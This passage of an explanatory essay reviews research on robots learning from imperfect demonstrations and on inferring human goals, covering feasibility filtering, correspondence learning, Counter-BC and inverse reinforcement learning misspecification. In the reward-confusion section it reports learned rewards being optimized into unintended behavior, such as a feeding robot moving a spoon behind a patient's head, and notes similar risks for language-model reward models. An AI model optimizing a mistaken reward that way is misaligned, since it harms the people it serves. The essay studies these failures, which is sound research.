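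Cao and colleagues also ran the bookshelf task on a real arm, with 5 demonstrations from the three-joint version and 43 from the seven-joint version. The feasibility MDP had a significantly higher success rate than each of the other three methods. Its average return was 2,746, with a standard deviation of 2,712. Each collision subtracts 10,000 points, so a few collisions in a hundred trials would explain that spread. However, the five three-joint demonstrations came from the learner's own body, and none of the comparison methods trained on those five alone, so the test doesn't show how much the other 43 contributed.

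### What the filter assumes and what it loses

Both feasibility methods assume that the demonstrator and the learner share a state space and a reward that depends only on the state. The learner must also be able to practice in its own environment. Cao suggests that camera images could serve as the shared state for two different arms. But the methods need a meaningful distance between states, and comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how far apart the arms are. Even with numerical states, the return on Swimmer fell when the researchers switched from straight-line distance to cosine distance, which ignores the length of the state vectors.

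The data must also contain enough useful demonstrations. Cao and colleagues say their method did worse than the demonstrators on Swimmer and HalfCheetah because too few of the demonstrations were feasible.

The filter's biggest weakness is that it gives infeasible demonstrations a low weight even when they reveal the goal. A path around the stack ends with the book in the empty space, where the three-joint arm should also put it and can do so by going over the stack. But the filter scores the whole path, so the ending gets the same low weight as the rest. If every seven-joint demonstration had gone around the stack, none would have been suitable for imitation, even though they all would have shown where the book belongs.

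Discounting makes the loss worse. Cao and colleagues use γ = 0.9, so a deviation at step 50 is weighted at only 0.5 percent, and one at step 100 at 0.003 percent. A robot that took a different route from the demonstrator but finished in exactly the right place would get almost no credit for the finish.

### Translating between bodies

Small children seem to do better. Cao notes in his dissertation that one- and two-year-olds can infer what an adult intends and do it with their own, very different bodies. In one study he cites, 12-month-olds carried out acts that other people had intended but not completed.

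Cao makes this remark to introduce correspondence learning, his approach to cross-domain demonstrations. In *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) learn to translate the states and actions of one robot into those of another. Under this translation, if the two robots start in matching states and take matching actions, they should arrive in matching states. That requirement alone isn't enough to identify the correct translation, because if each robot has two recorded trajectories, a translation that pairs them the wrong way round can satisfy it just as well.

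Wang and colleagues therefore add labels from people who judge whether two states match in one simple respect, such as the robot's location. They also check the translation over several steps instead of one, which keeps small errors from building up. In one test, Cao translated between a five-legged and a four-legged ant. The translated policy scored 971, close to the 992 of the best policy for the four-legged body, while an earlier method without either addition scored 448. With five-step checking but no labels, the policy scored 928. The translated policy fell much further short of the best policy between three-legged and two-legged versions of HalfCheetah, scoring 1,455 against 4,381.

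The labels add some information about the goal, because a person decides that the ant's location matters and the angles of its legs don't. But translation can't help the three-joint arm, because none of its motions corresponds to a curve around the books. When Cao and colleagues tried the earlier translation method on their Swimmer data, it scored 5, while GAIL scored 31 by imitating all the demonstrations.

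### Learning from a more limited demonstrator

Cao and colleagues leave open the opposite case, in which the demonstrator is more limited than the learner. The learner can then copy everything, so a feasibility filter removes nothing and the robot inherits the demonstrator's limits. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, addresses this problem. In one example, a person uses a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The person does the task correctly but slowly, although the arm could move along all the axes at once.

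Li and colleagues learn a reward from progress toward the goal instead of from the demonstrator's actions. A network estimates each state's proximity to the goal, which is δᵏ for a demonstrated state k steps before the end. With δ = 0.95, proximity is 0.36 20 steps from the goal, 0.60 10 steps away and 1 at the goal. The robot's reward for each step is the increase in proximity.

An earlier version of this idea trained the network to give low proximity to the states the robot visited on its own, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead find where the robot leaves familiar states and later returns to them, and fill in the values between. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it four steps later, at a point 10 steps from the goal. The three states in between count as 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps away, with proximities of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.53,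 so every step of the shortcut earns a reward.

In a grid world where the robot could move diagonally but the demonstrator could not, the demonstrator needed 32 steps and the shortest route took 24. The robot averaged 25.2 steps, while no competing method beat the demonstrator. This result depended on the settings, and with more pretraining the robot's average rose to 33.5. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the robot took 103 steps and the demonstrator took 264. The earlier proximity method took 113, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress rather than filling in the gaps. A real robot arm picked up a cube in 12 seconds with the new method and 100 seconds with behavior cloning.

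The method relies on every demonstration ending at the goal, and it needs a task with a clear goal state. It also treats every detour as wasted time, even one the demonstrator took on purpose, such as to avoid something fragile.

A reward for progress might recover some of what the feasibility filter loses, because the paths around the stack of books end in the right place. But Li and colleagues assume that the learner can do everything the demonstrator can, which isn't true of the three-joint arm. The arm couldn't reach many of the demonstrated states, so it would have few familiar points from which to interpolate the values. Li and colleagues did not test such a case.

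## Whether imperfect behavior reveals what people intend

In Cao's experiments, the researchers knew in advance what counted as success. They graded attempts at the bookshelf task with a formula that Cao gives in his dissertation:

r = −s − 10,000h + 5,000g

Here, s is the number of steps, h is 1 if the arm hits anything and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 if the book reaches the empty space. A high score shows that the robot did what the formula rewards. Inferring a person's intention is harder, because there is no formula to check the answer against.

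*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for inferring a reward from behavior. One is imitation, where a reward that misrepresents the person's goals is still useful if it helps the robot perform. The other is to learn what the person wants, which requires the reward itself to be right. Cao's methods serve the first aim. To serve the second, they would need a correct assumption about how people make mistakes, enough information to rule out competing goals, and some way to recognize good behavior that nobody demonstrated.

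### Telling goals from mistakes

Suppose an operator steers the arm to the shelf many times and knocks over the other books in one attempt out of ten. The recordings fit the explanation that the operator wants to avoid collisions and occasionally slips, but they also fit the absurd explanation that the operator wants collisions and is very bad at causing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They explain a policy π by a reward R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. Every planner has an opposite, −p, which treats any reward the way p would treat its negative. It follows that

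(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R behave identically, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them for longer or in other environments.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. (p, R) and (−p, −R) are about equally simple because they differ only by two minus signs. Some useless explanations are simpler than the true one. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and 0 for anything else, treats every mistake as intentional. A realistic explanation has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this detail makes it more complex, and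 their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

People still judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. The methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations contain such assumptions too. A ranking rules out −R if the person who made it was trying to put the better attempts first. ILEED models poor skill as random guessing, so it can't represent a demonstrator who is reliably wrong, and this excludes the anti-rational explanation. These methods are therefore consistent with the theorem, which implies that they need trusted information. More demonstrations won't expose an error in that information.

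### When the model of the person is wrong

The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the return the person can expect after taking that action, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If two actions have values of 2 and 1 and β is 1, the person takes the better one 73 percent of the time.

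Real mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A program that instead attributed the missed deadline to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

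*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how much irrational behavior interferes with inferring rewards and how much misunderstanding that behavior does. In one simulation, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which sometimes even made the reward easier to infer.

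In a 2022 analysis, Skalse and Abate work out which errors the standard models can tolerate, given unlimited data. A program that assumes perfect behavior tolerates none. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A clumsy operator may meet that condition, but the short-sighted person doesn't, because they usually make the wrong choice. The program must also have an exact model of how actions change the world and of how heavily the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in these two to do limited harm, but their analysis doesn't cover that case.

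Researchers disagree about how much harm a small error in the model of a person's behavior can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one pessimistic and one optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This hypothetical person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, so real people are unlikely to behave this way.

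The optimistic result puts a limit on the error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. D is the average divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and c measures how sharply those probabilities depend on the reward. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves the limit.

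The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity. This roughly means that making an action more rewarding should never make a person less inclined to take it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. In their experiments with simulated biases and with human players of a moon-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

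Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this distance between rewards can mislead. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching the goal are only 0.02 apart, yet a robot that maximizes the second will avoid the goal. The bound also assumes a single best-fitting reward, when usually many fit equally well. Using a measure that depends on how two rewards order all possible policies, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. The objection is strong because a robot acts on the order of its options, not the size of the numbers. Better models of people are still worth having, but a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn a nearly correct goal.

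Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what the person would do from a map and a reward. In one version, the network first learned from tasks with known rewards, and the program then searched for the rewards that best explained behavior in new tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal. In both, they assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks.

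Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network could only approximate a planner, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

### Rankings that fit more than one goal

Rankings avoid some of these problems, because the person only has to recognize the better attempt. But a correct ranking can fit several goals. Suppose two attempts at the bookshelf task both put the book in place, but one takes 200 steps and hits nothing, while the other takes 100 steps and hits the other books. Cao's formula gives them 4,800 and −5,100 points, so the slow, safe attempt ranks first. A reward of one point per step gives them 200 and 100 points, so the order is the same. CAIL's ranking loss would be zero for both rewards.

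The two rewards rank a fast, safe attempt and a slow one with a collision in opposite orders. Cao's formula gives the first 4,900 and the second −5,200, while the reward for slowness scores the second higher. Having a person rank that pair as well would distinguish between the two rewards, but someone first has to realize that they need to ask for that ranking.

In practice, a reward model can learn the wrong goal even from thousands of correct comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They made the data by adding different amounts of noise to a good policy and ranked the results by the true reward. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, using the same formula as T-REX.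 The table gives each model's accuracy on new comparisons and the success rates of robots trained on the learned and the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the spoon's position along that line predicted success almost as well as its distance from the mouth. The reward model therefore learned to favor moving the spoon farther in the same direction, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The robot successfully optimized this incorrect reward. The learned reward gave the resulting policy 277 points and the good policy 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129.

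Irrelevant inputs made such errors more likely. In the reaching task, the true reward ignores the arm's joint angles and speeds, and removing them from the input greatly improved the robot's performance. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reliably reveal the problem, since some models that were more than 99 percent accurate still produced bad policies. In his final chapter, Cao similarly warns that a robot with cameras, depth sensors and lidar may receive inputs that add nothing useful, and that its policy can overfit to them.

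Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and asking people further questions during training. A few comparisons that included a spoon behind the patient's head would probably have corrected the feeding reward. But more varied comparisons can't help if the situations never vary. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on this game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

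CAIL succeeded with two ranked demonstrations, but that single comparison can't have identified the goal. Still, because CAIL imitates demonstrations, it is unlikely to learn to put a spoon behind someone's head if no demonstration does so, even if its reward is wrong.

Developers often train language models with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of two answers. These comparisons can be ambiguous in the same way, for instance if the more accurate answers also happen to be longer, and Tien and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of unintended behavior in language models too. The result is harder to check than in the robot experiments, which had a true reward that produced the labels and exposed the failure. People who compare answers may want different things, in which case there is no single correct ranking. The robot results are therefore a reason to look for such errors in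 language models, but they don't measure how common those errors are.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

Weighting can't recover good behavior that is missing from the demonstrations. If p_demo(s, a) is the share of the data that consists of action a in state s, and w(s, a) is its weight, the new share is

p_new(s, a) = w(s, a) p_demo(s, a) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that 700 recordings show the robot gripping a tray by its left edge and 300 by its right edge, when it would be best to grip it in the middle. Weights of 0.1 and 3 change the shares from 70 and 30 percent to 7 and 93 percent. The share for the middle stays at zero whatever the weights are.

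A trained policy can still do something new, because neural networks interpolate between their examples. A network that averaged the two grips would happen to grip the middle. But if some demonstrators had steered left of an obstacle and others right, the same averaging would drive the robot into it. Nothing in the network's weights distinguishes the case where the average works from the case where it should be avoided.

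T-REX and D-REX can go beyond the demonstrated behavior, since a learned reward also scores actions that nobody took. This helps only if the reward is right, as the feeding robot example shows. Rankings also can't expose a mistake that every demonstrator makes. If they all scratch the shelf by dragging the book along it, the ranking contains no evidence that scratching the shelf is bad.

### Inferring the intended action from nearby ones

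Another approach is to assume that people meant to do something close to what they did. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, use this assumption in a method called Counter-BC, which needs no labels, rankings or practice runs. For each demonstrated action a, it treats every action within a radius Δ as one the person might have meant.

The policy assigns each of these candidates a probability π(a′|s). Counter-BC rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the radius, which gives π̄(a′|s), and then minimizes the sum of

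−π̄(a′|s) log π(a′|s)

over all the candidates and demonstrations. This loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses one action inside the radius, which needn't be the one the person took. A neural network tends to give similar answers in similar states, so it settles on actions that fit several demonstrations at once.

For example, suppose that three people in nearly the same state steer by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the radius is 0.2. The candidates run from −0.1 to 0.3 for the first person, from 0 to 0.4 for the second, and from 0.3 to 0.7 for the third. Only 0.3 fits all three, so Counter-BC can learn it even though nobody chose it and weighting would leave it at zero.

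Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC with 20 people who used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. Each person recorded two minutes of play, including misses and off-center hits. They trained policies on 200 to 3,200 recorded state-action pairs, with 50 training runs per method in total. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than three alternatives: ordinary behavior cloning, a simplified version of ILEED, and a method that favors people's most common actions. It also took less time per hit. The simplified ILEED moved the arm about as little per hit as Counter-BC did, but mainly because the arm stayed near its starting position and often missed.

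In simulation, Counter-BC improved on behavior cloning by 10 percent in a driving task at an intersection, 39 percent in balancing a pole, and 21 percent in moving a can with a robot arm. In a racing game, the improvement was 2,370 percent, mostly because behavior cloning did so badly. The comparison with ILEED is less informative, because ILEED relies on information about who made each demonstration, which the simplified version lacked.

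The air hockey results are good evidence that small, inconsistent errors can cancel out when a policy is trained to find a common explanation for the demonstrations. They don't extend to shared errors. If all three people had steered by 0.5 when they meant to steer by 0.3, then 0.5 would fit the data perfectly, and nothing in the data would lead Counter-BC to a different value.

Choosing a radius also means assuming how large people's mistakes are. Sagheb and Losey suggest values between 0.2 for skilled demonstrators and 0.5 for beginners, on a scale where the largest action is 1. If the radius is too large, Counter-BC can do worse than behavior cloning. With an unlimited radius, any policy that always makes a confident choice has the lowest possible loss, regardless of the demonstrations. Simplicity therefore helps here only because the radius keeps the policy close to the data, which is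 a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's point.

Counter-BC also assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to teach the same thing. If some people steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, it will probably learn only one route. That may be harmless, but if the demonstrators have different goals, Counter-BC is likely to learn one and ignore the other. Sagheb and Losey suggest sorting the demonstrations by intent first, but someone would already have to know the intent behind each one.

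### The limits that Cao lists

Cao's final chapter is about robotics and doesn't discuss human values. He writes that current imitation learning lets robots copy only behavior already in the demonstrations, and he presents his work as a step toward wider use of imperfect data. He lists several limits, including that CAIL needs useful demonstrations and matching dynamics, and that the feasibility methods can't handle poor demonstrations that the robot can copy.

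In an appendix, he explains that the feasibility filter gives each trajectory a single score because the imitation algorithm learns from complete trajectories. If one segment is harmful or far from feasible, he considers the rest of the trajectory useless to the algorithm. This rule makes sense for imitation but not for inferring the goal.

Confidence transfer requires the two robots' environments to correspond. Cao hopes to relax this requirement so that only their confidence scores need to match. For correspondence learning, he would like a program to find the features to match, using fewer human labels. That would save work, but it could remove the information those labels provide about the goal.
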